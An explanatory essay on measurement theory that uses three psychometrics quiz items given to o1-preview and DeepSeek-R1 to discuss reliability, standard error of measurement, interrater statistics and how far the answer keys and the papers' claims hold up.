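# Measurement-theory exam questions as a test of language models: what they can and cannot show

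## What is measurement theory, and why examine a language model in it?

In education and psychology, measurement theory is the study of how tests measure people. Practitioners also call it educational measurement or psychometrics. It is a different subject from measure theory, which is a branch of pure mathematics. Measurement theory deals mostly with things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, reading ability or knowledge of algebra. A teacher, for example, has to infer a pupil's grasp of algebra from the answers to a set of items, where an item is one test question together with its scoring rule. The theory is about how to make that inference well and how far to trust it.

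*Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a very broad survey of one language model, includes a test of the model on three quiz questions from a first-year graduate course in measurement theory. Such a course teaches students how to judge examinations, so its methods also apply to the exam given to the model.

Examinations are much older than measurement theory. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace the testing of Chinese officials back more than 3,000 years, to trials that included archery, music and arithmetic. The ideas and statistics for judging how good a test is emerged only between about 1860 and 1910. Much of the mathematics comes from the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who applied correlation, then a new tool, to test scores. Harold Gulliksen, summarizing the subject in 1950, wrote that nearly all its useful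 basic formulas were already in Spearman's early papers.

### True scores and errors

Psychometricians call the model that grew out of Spearman's work classical test theory. It splits a score in two:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the observed score, say the number of right answers, $T$ is the true score, and $E$ is the error in that one sitting. The name "true score" is slightly misleading, because $T$ is an average. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the average score a person would get over endless independent sittings of the same test, assuming she forgets the items after each one. $E$ is the difference between her score on the day and that average, due to things like a lucky guess, a headache or a misread word. It averages zero over the imaginary sittings, and the model also assumes that it is uncorrelated with $T$ across people.

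Because of that last assumption the variances simply add up. (The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean; the standard deviation, or SD, is its square root.) Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that is due to true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

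Solving for the error variance and taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between an observed score and the true score:

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

Suppose a class takes a 40-item test, the scores have a standard deviation of 6, and the reliability is 0.75. The variance is 36, of which 27 is true-score variance and 9 is error variance, and the standard error of measurement is 6 × √(1 − 0.75) = 3 points. If errors are roughly normal and about equally large for everyone, a student's score will fall within 3 points of her true score about two times in three. Two students who scored 28 and 30 could easily change places if they took the test again.

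Suppose a more uniform class takes the same test and the SD of its scores is only 4. If the error variance is still 9, the true variance is 16 − 9 = 7 and the reliability drops to 7/16, or about 0.44. Each student's score is as precise as before, but the students differ less from one another. Reliability therefore describes a particular group's scores, and a figure from one group may not hold for another.

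Nobody can observe $T$ directly, and researchers cannot separate true variance from error variance using only the total scores from a single sitting. As Chen and colleagues point out, every method of estimating reliability needs a further assumption that creates a repeated measurement. Researchers may test the same people twice (test-retest), write two equivalent versions of the test (parallel forms), or compare one half of the items with the other (split-half). The most familiar index, Cronbach's alpha, is calculated from how much the items on a single test vary together.

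Error also has a narrower meaning in the model than in everyday speech. On a mathematics test full of long word problems, a pupil who is still learning English may lose about the same number of points to the wording at every sitting. Because this loss does not average out, it lowers her true score and is not part of $E$. A test can therefore be highly reliable and still measure reading when its makers wanted to measure mathematics, and no reliability coefficient will reveal this.

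### Constructs and validity

A construct is the attribute that a test's makers want to measure. Examples in *Validity*, the first chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), include mathematics achievement, depression and self-esteem. Three American bodies write the *Standards* together: AERA (the American Educational Research Association), APA (the American Psychological Association) and NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education). They define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use.

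On this view, validity is a property of the interpretation. The three bodies call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. One of their examples is a mathematics test that a school uses to place pupils in their next course. Good evidence that the scores work for placement does not justify using them to decide who moves up a grade or to rate teachers, because each use rests on different assumptions and needs its own support.

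Psychologists reached this view gradually. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, a chapter of the textbook the quiz course drew on, begins with a 1939 definition, under which a valid test measures "what it is supposed to measure". Her counterexample is an imaginary online test of extroversion whose developers define an extrovert as someone who talks loudly, and who ask people whether others find them too loud. The test measures what its developers intended, but it would probably be a poor way for a company to choose telemarketers. A related mistake, which the psychologist Norman Cliff called the nominalistic fallacy, is to assume that a test measures something because its name implies that it does.

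Researchers next tried correlating the test with a better measure of the same thing. For most constructs no better measure existed, and where one did, there was often little reason to build a new test. By 1954 the official standards listed four separate kinds of validity, and researchers got into the habit of collecting a little evidence for each, whether or not it helped explain the scores. Samuel Messick argued against this for decades. He thought that evidence about what the items cover and what the scores correlate with belonged in one overall judgement, because both help show what the scores mean. In 1989 he wrote that "construct validity embraces almost all forms of validity evidence".

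In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane turned this into something more like a procedure. The person who wants to use a score writes out the inferences that lead from the answers to the conclusion, with the assumptions behind each one, and then asks how plausible each inference is. The approach applies easily to a language model. We can observe that a model answered certain items correctly. To conclude that it knows reliability theory, we have to infer from a handful of items to a whole topic. To conclude that it could help run a testing programme, we have to make a further inference, from an exam to a job, which needs its own evidence.

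Bandalos writes that no definition of validity has everyone's agreement, and some critics object that the official one conflates what a score means with whether anybody should use it. The dispute matters less here than it might, because even someone who thinks of validity as a property of the test has to show that the scores reflect the construct.

In the *Validity* chapter, AERA, APA and NCME describe two general ways for that to fail. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a test of anxiety does if it records only bodily reactions and ignores thoughts and feelings. Or something outside the construct can affect the scores, as reading skill did in the word problems above. They also list kinds of relevant evidence, including how people arrive at their answers. If a test is meant to show mathematical reasoning, they write, it is important to find out whether test takers are reasoning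 or only following a routine that happens to fit those items. They had human pupils in mind, but this concern is especially relevant to language models.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards* was still current in mid-2026. The three bodies have begun a revision, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced who would carry it out. NCME's *Testing Standards* page presents the 2014 text, which has been free to read since March 2021.

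### What a graduate course covers

The eleven exam questions in *Selected topics in psychometrics* (2024), from a course in the 2024/25 academic year, give a fair idea of what measurement theory covers. The first three are about ways of gathering validity evidence, methods of describing a test's internal structure, and the definition of reliability, with some ways of estimating and raising it. To study internal structure, researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables that would explain why some items correlate. If a health questionnaire is meant to measure physical and emotional discomfort separately, its items should fall into two clusters.

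After that the course turns to single items. Item analysis asks how hard an item is and how well it discriminates, that is, whether people who do well on the whole test also tend to get that item right. Several of the questions then concern item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of a right answer from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a person of ability $\theta$ facing an item of difficulty $b$ answers correctly with probability

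$$P = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half, and when ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. IRT models with more parameters add up to three for each item: how sharply it separates strong from weak test takers, the chance that a very weak test taker guesses right, and the chance that a very strong one slips. Classical test theory works with the total score and suits people who all answer the same items. IRT treats person and item separately, so it can put people who answered different items on one scale. This lets computerized adaptive tests, the subject of the last question on the list, choose each new item based on the answers so far.

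Another question covers item bias, which psychometricians study as differential item functioning. An item shows it when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reading passage on a topic that either men or women have more experience with. The corresponding condition for fairness is measurement invariance, which holds when people who are equal on the construct have the same distribution of answers regardless of group.

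Nearly all of the eleven questions on the *Selected topics* list require the student to define, describe or discuss something. One requires the student to derive the meaning of the four parameters just mentioned, and none includes data to analyse. An exam like that can test whether someone understands the concepts well, but it gives little evidence of whether they could find the faulty item in a real test.

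### Why test a language model on this?

A language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a text continues, and then trained further to give useful answers. A reasoning model is a language model that produces a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was an early one. It works step by step by default, while its predecessor GPT-4 could do so when asked. This behavior is better understood as a result of training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good outputs) to improve the intermediate steps, although Zhong and colleagues describe it as part of the model's architecture.

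Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items scored in a common way. Zhong and colleagues thought the standard benchmarks were too narrow and too easy to manipulate, and tested o1-preview on 27 kinds of task, from chip design to art education. One was educational measurement and psychometrics. People with more than ten years of research and teaching experience in a graduate course at James Madison University, in Virginia, assembled its items from quizzes for an introductory course called Measurement Theory, which followed Bandalos's textbook.

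Zhong and colleagues say they included the field because it is small. They report that between 2007 and 2016, the number of doctorates a year in areas such as educational statistics and educational testing ranged from 128 (in 2012) to 157 (in 2015). From this they infer "potential limitations in training datasets", since few specialists would produce less research and so less text for a model to learn from. If that were right, the field would make an interesting test, because a model could rely less on having seen the material many times before.

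But this scarcity is an assumption about the training data that nobody has measured. The number of doctorates is at best a rough guide to the number of specialists, and a rougher one to how much they and everyone else have written. OpenAI has not published what o1-preview learned from, so outsiders cannot check. Zhong and colleagues themselves describe the field as closely intertwined with education, psychology and statistics, and people in those much larger fields also write about reliability and validity. The *Standards* are free online, and the publisher of the course textbook has put an excerpt from its validity chapter on the web. This makes scarcity a doubtful premise for a first-year quiz, though it doesn't prove that any particular passage was in the training data. The argument is stronger for specialised topics, such as the finer points of estimating IRT models, than for the definition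 of reliability, which any introductory textbook will give.

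## What were the models asked, and what did they answer?

The exam has only three questions, which Zhong and colleagues picked from the course quizzes as representative. One is about making a test longer, one about the standard error of measurement and one about the consistency of raters. They gave each question to o1-preview and printed the model's whole answer above the answer key. They colored the answer green where it matched the key, yellow where it matched in part and red where it did not.

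In April 2025 a second group gave the same items to another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced both, so the results are a poor guide to what models can do now. Nobody appears to have published a re-test of these three items on a model from 2026.

In the coding part of their study, Zhong and colleagues allowed the model three attempts at each problem. They print one answer to each measurement item and mention no others. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the printed answers might not be typical.

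### Making a test longer

A test with 10 questions has a reliability of 0.70. What reliability does the Spearman-Brown prophecy formula predict if the test's makers add 10 more questions of equal quality? The answer key gives 0.82.

The formula follows from the model $X = T + E$ in a few lines. A student scores $X_1 = T + E_1$ on the old ten questions and $X_2 = T + E_2$ on the new ten. "Equal quality" must mean that her true score is the same on both sets and that the two errors are independent and have the same variance.

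Real tests only approximate this. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, show the scores of 199 eighth-grade pupils on two 30-item mathematics tests designed to be equally difficult. Many pupils scored similarly on both, but one went from 5 to 16 and another from 27 to 16.

The score on the 20-question test is the sum of the two parts:

$$X_1 + X_2 = 2T + E_1 + E_2$$

Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so the true part now has a variance of $4\,\mathrm{Var}(T)$. The errors behave differently. Because they are unrelated, they sometimes cancel, and their variances just add up to $2\,\mathrm{Var}(E)$. The reliability of the longer test, which is still true variance over total variance, is therefore

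$$\frac{4\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(T) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If we scale the scores on the original test to have a variance of 1, a reliability of 0.70 means that the true variance is 0.70 and the error variance is 0.30. On the longer test these become 2.80 and 0.60, so its reliability is 2.80/3.40, or 0.82.

For a test $k$ times as long, the true variance grows by a factor of $k^2$ and the error variance by a factor of $k$. Writing $r$ for the old reliability gives the general formula:

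$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{k^2 r}{k^2 r + k(1 - r)} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}$$

With $k = 2$ and $r = 0.70$ this is 1.40/1.70, or 0.8235. The gains get smaller as the test grows. A third set of ten questions would raise the reliability only to 0.875, and reaching 0.90 would take 39 questions in all.

The derivation does not require the parts to be questions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of five AI judges, estimating the reliability of their combined verdict from the correlations between pairs of judges. The condition about equal quality then means that the judges must be interchangeable. Because the judges are models from different companies, the paper treats the result as an upper bound.

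o1-preview stated the general formula, worked out $k$ as 20/10, substituted the numbers and arrived at 0.8235, which it rounded to 0.82. Zhong and colleagues took this as a sign of "a strong understanding of this foundational area". That seems generous, since the question names the formula. What remains is to recall it, to see that $k$ is 2 and to do one division. The only real trap is $k$: a student who put in 10, the number of added questions, would get 0.96. The model avoided that mistake and laid out its steps clearly. It didn't explain why the formula holds, but then nobody had asked it to.

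### Kelly's score

In one question, a set of test scores has a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 2, and a student called Kelly scored 28. The models had to choose the range that contains her true score with 95% confidence. The options are 22–34, 27–39, 26–30 and 24–32, and the answer marked correct is 24–32.

*Standard Error of Measurement*, a teaching module by Harvill (1991), gives the facts about the normal curve that a student needs. About 68% of the area lies within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within 1.96 and 99% within 2.58. Teachers usually round 1.96 up to 2. Two standard errors of measurement (SEMs) are 4 points, so the range around 28 runs from 24 to 32.

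Two of the wrong options seem designed to catch particular mistakes. The range 26–30 extends one SEM on either side of Kelly's score, which would be correct for 68% confidence, and 22–34 extends three. The range 27–39 isn't centered on the score. The item therefore tests little beyond whether a student knows how many SEMs correspond to 95% confidence.

o1-preview used the unrounded multiplier. It calculated a margin of 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 and a range from 24.08 to 31.92, compared all four options with that range, and picked 24–32 as the closest. Zhong and colleagues called the response solid and saw in it an ability to apply measurement concepts "to real-world test scenarios".

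The scenario is a common one, though. Harvill's worked example also has an SEM of 2, with a true score of 50 and a 95% range of 46 to 54. SUNY Cortland's *Standard Error of Measurement*, a university teaching page, uses the same SEM for a student with an observed score of 25. A model's training data could have included a nearly identical problem, and a correct answer doesn't show whether it did. There is also a technical objection to centering the range on the observed score, which Harvill describes as an approximation, so the answer key may not be strictly right.

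### Which measures are for raters?

The last item is a choose-all-that-apply question about which of four statistics measure interrater reliability. It contains no arithmetic and is the only item o1-preview got wrong, according to the answer key.

Interrater agreement means that two people who mark the same essays give them the same marks. Interrater reliability, in the narrow sense, means that they rank the essays in the same order. If one marker is always exactly a point harsher than the other, they never agree on a mark but rank the essays identically. Many people also use "interrater reliability" broadly, for any index of how consistent raters are with each other, which does not separate the two ideas.

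The four options are:

- **Nominal agreement**, the percentage of cases that the raters put in the same category.
- **Intraclass correlation (ICC)**, an index for numerical ratings that compares how much the essays differ from one another with how much the raters differ over the same essay. It has several versions, and some of them ignore a constant difference in harshness.
- **Cohen's kappa**, which corrects the percentage of agreement for chance. If two raters agree on 80% of the essays and would have agreed on 50% by luck, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.
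- **Coefficient alpha**, another name for Cronbach's alpha.

The answer key lists ICC and coefficient alpha. o1-preview chose nominal agreement, ICC and Cohen's kappa. If we treat the item as four yes-or-no decisions, the model matched the key only on ICC.

o1-preview's explanation is more informative than its choice of letters. It correctly described nominal agreement as a simple percentage that is not adjusted for chance, and kappa as agreement beyond chance. It noted that ICC suits continuous data and comes in different forms. It rejected alpha because alpha measures how closely the items of a test are related. Its summary described the three chosen statistics as measures of "agreement or consistency between different raters", which is the broad sense of the term.

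Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that all four definitions were correct but still marked the answer wrong. They attributed the mistake to a "lack of understanding of the connections between key concepts", in an area where the training data might be thin. However, the model evidently had enough text to learn from, since it could define four specialised statistics and say when to use each. A simpler explanation is that o1-preview interpreted "interrater reliability" broadly while the instructors meant it narrowly. In that case, whether the model or the question is at fault depends on whether the answer key is right.

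### How Zhong and colleagues read the results

Overall, they wrote that o1-preview had a solid grasp of standard psychometric concepts, "equivalent to or beyond" the level of a first-year master's or doctoral student in the field. They also reported that it had trouble telling closely related concepts apart, even in simple questions.

The paper gives no students' scores on these items, so the comparison is a judgement by experienced teachers, not a measured result. The basis for "beyond" is also unclear. The items come from a first-year quiz, and a first-year student who had done the reading could be expected to get both calculations right. Success on them can't show that anyone is above first-year level, and three items are very few even for showing that someone has reached it.

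The three items are also part of AGI-Benchmark 1.0, in which Zhong and colleagues gathered the tasks from all 27 parts of the study. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities.) Zhong and colleagues describe existing benchmarks such as MMLU as mostly question-answering and multiple choice, and write that theirs tests multi-step reasoning in new contexts and "resists manipulation and memorization".

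This is a poor description of the measurement items. Two of the three are multiple choice, and the third requires a single substitution into a formula named in the question. The claim about memorization is also weak for these items. Zhong and colleagues had experts write new questions for the parts on geology and the study of early humans so that the model couldn't have seen them in training, but for measurement theory they used existing quiz questions and describe no similar precaution.

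Zhong and colleagues also classify educational measurement oddly. They divide the 27 categories among five headings, which they call cognitive faculties: reasoning, planning, diagnosis, reflection, and creation and design. Educational measurement is under creation and design, together with chip design, code generation and art education. None of the three items requires the model to create or design anything, so the two correct answers are not evidence of creativity or of skill at designing tests. Writing a short algebra test, or planning how to check whether teachers mark essays consistently, would have fitted the heading. The other headings are loose too, with problems about random processes under diagnosis and medical knowledge questions under planning.

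### The same items with DeepSeek-R1

Gu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Technology and Humanities*, repeated seven parts of the study with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compared its answers with those of o1-preview. Three of the researchers, Bochen Xu, Tianming Liu and Bao Ge, had also worked on the original paper, so this isn't an independent replication.

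R1 got 0.82 for the longer test and 24–32 for Kelly, by the same steps as o1-preview. On the rater item, it chose ICC and Cohen's kappa. It left out nominal agreement because a raw percentage does not correct for chance, and it left out alpha for the same reason as o1-preview. Whether a statistic corrects for chance is a sensible distinction, but the answer key is based on a different one.

| Item | Key | o1-preview, 2024 paper | o1-preview, 2025 paper | DeepSeek-R1 |
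|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer test | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Kelly's score | 24–32 | 24–32 | 24–32 | 24–32 |
| Rater measures | ICC, alpha | nominal agreement, ICC, kappa | ICC, kappa | ICC, kappa |

For the item in the last row, Gu and colleagues write that both models "correctly identified" ICC and kappa, but the key they print under the answers is ICC and alpha, as in the original study. By that key, both models got the item wrong and scored two out of three. Gu and colleagues might have had good reasons to reject the key, but they give none and don't mention the contradiction.

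Gu and colleagues say that they took the o1-preview answers from the 2024 paper, yet the answers they print are different for all three items. The two calculations have the same results but much shorter working. The answer to the rater item changes from treating nominal agreement as a correct choice to calling it "not typically considered a robust measure". The o1-preview answers on public health policy, by contrast, are almost word for word the same in both papers.

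Perhaps someone ran the measurement items through o1-preview again and nobody updated the text. If so, the model gave two different answers to the same question, and the one that Zhong and colleagues analyzed was partly due to chance. But this is only a guess, and the different answers could have come from another version of the model or from an editing mistake.

The switch matters for Gu and colleagues' conclusions. They mainly find that, on these items, R1 gives more in-depth explanations, while o1-preview is efficient and concise. For example, they praise R1 for analyzing why the other options in the Kelly item are wrong. In the 2024 paper, however, o1-preview goes through all four options one at a time, while R1 rejects the three wrong ones in a single sentence. With the original answers, Gu and colleagues would probably have had to reverse their judgement on that item.

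The two papers also name different sources for the questions. Zhong and colleagues say the items came from quizzes for a course that followed Bandalos's textbook. Gu and colleagues say they selected three "research questions" from a book called *Advances in Educational and Psychological Measurement*, but their reference list gives the title as *Advances in Educational and Psychological Testing*, by Ronald Hambleton and Jac Zaal. The items are worded identically in both papers. Zhong and colleagues' earlier account is more likely to be right because it names the course and the university.

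Gu and colleagues also describe the exam's content differently. They say it covers the validity of standardized tests, adaptive testing and the impact of measurement error on educational outcomes, but no item is about validity or adaptive testing. They credit o1-preview with excelling at "predictive analytics" and R1 with a talent for proposing innovative test designs, but answering these three questions required neither skill.

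## Are the answer keys right?

The answer to the first item, 0.82, follows directly from the formula, but the keys to the other two are harder to judge. The rater item needs the closer look because it is the only item that either model got wrong.

### Five essays, two markers

Suppose two teachers mark the same five essays. The first gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second gives each essay one point more. How consistent they are depends heavily on which of the item's four statistics we use.

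Nominal agreement is 0, because no essay got the same mark from both.

The general formula for Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of identical marks and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each mark. Each teacher used five different marks once each, and both used 2, 3, 4 and 5, so they would agree by chance on 4 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.16 of the essays. Kappa is therefore (0 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about −0.19, which means the teachers agreed less often than expected by chance.

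Coefficient alpha normally describes the items of a test, but the formula works just as well with raters in their place. For $k$ raters it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the variances of each rater's marks}}{\text{variance of the summed marks}}\right)$$

Each teacher's marks have a variance of 2.5, using the sample formula, which divides by four instead of five. The summed marks are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, with a variance of 10. So alpha is 2 × (1 − 5/10) = 1, the highest possible value.

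The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance between essays as a share of that variance plus error:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between essays}}{\text{variance between essays} + \text{error variance}}$$

The ICC depends on whether the second teacher's generosity counts as error. In the consistency form it doesn't, and the two sets of marks differ in no other way, so the ICC is 1. The absolute-agreement form adds the variance between teachers, 0.5, to the variance between essays, 2.5, in the denominator, so the ICC is 2.5/3.0, or about 0.83.

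Conversely, judges can agree closely and still have a low ICC. *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* (Tinsley and Weiss, 1975) gives a made-up example in which three judges rate ten counselors for empathy on a nine-point scale. All the ratings fall between 3 and 5, and for seven of the ten counselors the judges are within a point of each other. The ICC is still around zero, because the counselors' ratings are so similar that the small disagreements between judges are as large as the differences between counselors.

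### The case for the key

Agreement and consistency are different, and some authors, such as Tinsley and Weiss, reserve the word "reliability" for consistency. Tinsley and Weiss want researchers to report both agreement and consistency. *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) were proposed* (2011), by Kottner, Audige and colleagues, also separates agreement from reliability. It defines agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical, and reliability as the ability of a measurement to tell people or objects apart.

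The course textbook, Bandalos's *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, follows the same convention. Its ninth chapter, "Interrater Agreement and Reliability", treats nominal agreement and Cohen's kappa as measures of agreement, and coefficient alpha and the ICC as measures of reliability. The answer key uses the same division, so it is not a clerical error, and a student who had done the reading would know what the question meant.

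The distinction also matters in practice. In another of Tinsley and Weiss's examples, three judges rank ten counselors in the same order but give average ratings of 3, 5 and 7. The ICC is 1.00 if we ignore the difference in level and 0.18 if we count it as error. The difference is harmless if all three judges rate everyone and only the order matters, but if each counselor is rated by only one judge, it is very unfair to whoever gets the harsh one. Someone who can't tell agreement from reliability could report the 1.00 and miss the problem, so an instructor has good reason to test whether students know the difference.

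### The case against it

Many researchers simply don't use the words this way. McHugh, in a 2012 guide for medical researchers, defines interrater reliability as the extent of agreement among the people collecting the data, and calls kappa the key statistic for measuring it. McHugh's partial list of suitable statistics includes percent agreement, kappa and the ICC, the three that o1-preview chose. It doesn't include coefficient alpha. (It does include Krippendorff's alpha, which is a different statistic.)

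Other papers also define interrater reliability broadly. In *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark, 2018), it covers "agreement, consistency, or shared variance" among raters. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012) gives worked examples for kappa and the ICC, the two statistics DeepSeek-R1 picked.

The broad usage is still common. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), a study of a form that eight raters filled in from medical records, has a section headed "Interrater reliability" that contains only percentage agreement and a version of kappa for several raters. Even these two measures of agreement can give opposite impressions of the same ratings. On one question the raters agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.027. This can happen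 when nearly all the answers are the same, because raters would then nearly always agree by chance.

Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) are reviewing the literature to update the 2011 guidelines. In *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, they distinguish reliability from agreement, but write that people often use the terms interchangeably and that the distinction still causes confusion.

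Even Tinsley and Weiss don't support a clean division of the four statistics. They say the distinction disappears when raters sort things into unordered categories, such as diagnoses. Two raters either choose the same diagnosis or they don't, so neither can be consistently a point higher than the other. Tinsley and Weiss's preference for calling the result agreement is only a choice of label.

They also discuss weighted kappa, which treats some disagreements as more serious than others, and note that it is identical to an intraclass correlation if the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two ratings. For the two teachers, this weighted kappa is 0.80, ordinary kappa is −0.19, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.83. The small gap between 0.80 and 0.83 is a sample-size effect. It is hard to see a sharp boundary between the two kinds of statistic when changing the weights can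 turn one into the other.

The key has a stronger case than the models on alpha, however. Both models rejected alpha because it is an index for test items. That is its usual use, but the calculation above shows that it also works for raters. Tinsley and Weiss give a formula for the reliability of several judges' combined ratings, and when differences in level are left out of the error, it is algebraically the same as alpha. Putting the single-judge ICC into the Spearman-Brown formula, the subject of the quiz's first item, also gives alpha. So anyone who accepts the ICC as a measure of interrater reliability has little reason to reject alpha.

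The key seems fair only to students of this course. The question does not mention the textbook's definitions, and nothing else indicated to the models that "reliability" excluded agreement. Zhong and colleagues wrote that o1-preview had "incorrectly identified" nominal agreement and kappa, but much of the field would call those choices correct. The one option it left out is the only evidence of a real gap in its knowledge.

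### How much the score depends on the key

There are several ways to score a choose-all-that-apply item. The strictest gives credit only if the test taker is right about every option. Another treats the item as four separate yes-or-no decisions and counts the right ones, including options correctly left blank. The table shows o1-preview's answer from the 2024 paper scored this way against three possible keys.

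| Options counted as correct | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, alpha (the printed key) | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| ICC, kappa | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Nominal agreement, ICC, kappa | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

R1 scores higher than o1-preview under the first two keys and lower under the third. With all-or-nothing scoring, both models fail under the first key, which is the one Gu and colleagues printed. Only R1 passes under the second, which they assumed in their discussion, and only o1-preview passes under the third. If we use the o1-preview answer from their paper instead, the two models made the same choices and tie under every key.

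A fourth possible key marks all four options correct. It applies if "interrater reliability" means any index of consistency between raters and alpha is such an index. Under this key, o1-preview would score 3 and R1 would score 2. This is arguably the most coherent version of the broad reading, and neither model gave that answer.

As a baseline for the yes-or-no scores, tossing a coin for each option would get 2 of 4 on average under any key. Ticking nothing would also get 2 of 4 under the printed key. o1-preview's 1 of 4 is below chance, although coin-tossing would score 1 or lower about 31% of the time. A third scoring rule, which adds a point for each correct tick and subtracts one for each wrong tick, gives o1-preview −1 and R1 0. None of these scores is a good description of a model that could explain what all four statistics usually do.

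### Where is Kelly's true score?

The keyed range for Kelly's true score, 24–32, is the standard textbook answer. One could object that it is centered on 28, the score she happened to get.

Suppose the average score in Kelly's group is 20. Some people who scored 28 have a true score of 26 and were lucky, while others have a true score of 30 and were unlucky. In a group centered on 20, true scores of 26 are more common than true scores of 30, so the lucky ones outnumber the unlucky ones. On average, people who scored 28 therefore have a true score somewhat below 28.

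The usual correction is named after the American statistician Truman Kelley (the resemblance to the name in the question is presumably a coincidence):

$$\hat{T} = r X + (1 - r) M$$

$\hat{T}$ is the estimated true score, $X$ the observed score, $M$ the group mean and $r$ the reliability. The formula comes from ordinary regression, where the slope for predicting the true score $T$ from $X$ is their covariance divided by the variance of $X$. Because error is uncorrelated with the true score, the covariance of $T$ and $X$ equals the variance of $T$. The slope is therefore true variance over observed variance, which is the definition of reliability.

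The item gives neither the group's mean nor the reliability, so we have to invent figures to apply this to Kelly. A mean of 20, a standard deviation of 4 and a reliability of 0.75 give the right standard error of measurement, 4 × √(1 − 0.75) = 2. Kelly's estimated true score is then 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 20 = 26.

The spread changes too, because the standard deviation of true scores among people with the same observed score is the standard error of measurement times the square root of the reliability, or 2 × √0.75 ≈ 1.73. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, the 95% range is 26 ± 1.96 × 1.73, or about 22.6 to 29.4.

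The two ranges make different claims:

- The textbook range is about a procedure. Take a person with any true score, test her over and over, and each time mark off 1.96 standard errors on either side of her score. About 95% of these ranges will contain her true score. This needs no information about anyone else.
- Kelley's range is about the people who scored 28. In the imagined group, about 95% of them have true scores between 22.6 and 29.4. This does need information about the group, and it changes if the group does.

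The item asks where "we can have 95% confidence that Kelly's true score falls", which many readers will take in the second sense. In the imagined group, the keyed range of 24–32 contains the true scores of only about 88% of the people who scored 28. Only one option, 22–34, would contain at least 95% of them, and it would contain about 99%.

With other figures the problem nearly disappears. If the standard deviation were 10 and the standard error of measurement still 2, the reliability would be 0.96, Kelly's estimated true score 27.7, and her range about 23.8 to 31.5. If the group's average were above 28, her estimate would go up instead of down. A test taker can't work out any of this from the question and so has to use the textbook method, which makes 24–32 the right choice among the four.

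Even if a school had all the figures, it might still prefer the textbook range, because Kelley's formula gives two students with identical scores different estimates if their groups have different averages. Those estimates may well be the best predictions, but the difference would be hard to justify to the student who gets the lower one.

Both models used the textbook method and didn't mention the group. That was reasonable, since mentioning it would earn no credit in this format. But it means their correct answers aren't evidence that either model knew the assumptions behind the range.

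### Errors in larger benchmarks

Other tests have doubtful answer keys too. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for years one of the most popular benchmarks for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. More than 9% were faulty. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

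The error rate varied widely by subject. In virology it was 57%, and about a third of the questions checked had the wrong answer marked as correct. Many of these were easy questions, so the mistakes may have come from copying the textbook's answers incorrectly. In a formal logic question, one formula was marked correct and another wrong, although they differed only by a pair of brackets and meant the same thing. An econometrics question referred to "equation 16" but didn't include it.

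Gema and colleagues sort the errors into five types: unclear questions, unclear options, no correct option, more than one correct option, and a wrong key. They find missing context especially hard to catch. Some of the law questions, for example, assume American law without stating it. The rater item has a similar flaw, since it assumes one textbook's vocabulary. An expert who shared the assumption would probably not notice the problem.

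Removing the virology questions with such errors moved the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from eighth place among ten models to a four-way tie for first. Gema and colleagues report a larger jump, from 16th to first, but the 16th place is from a long public leaderboard and the first place is among only those ten models. The tied leaders scored 0.93 and the three models behind them scored 0.91, a difference of one question, since only 43 of the 100 virology questions were free of errors.

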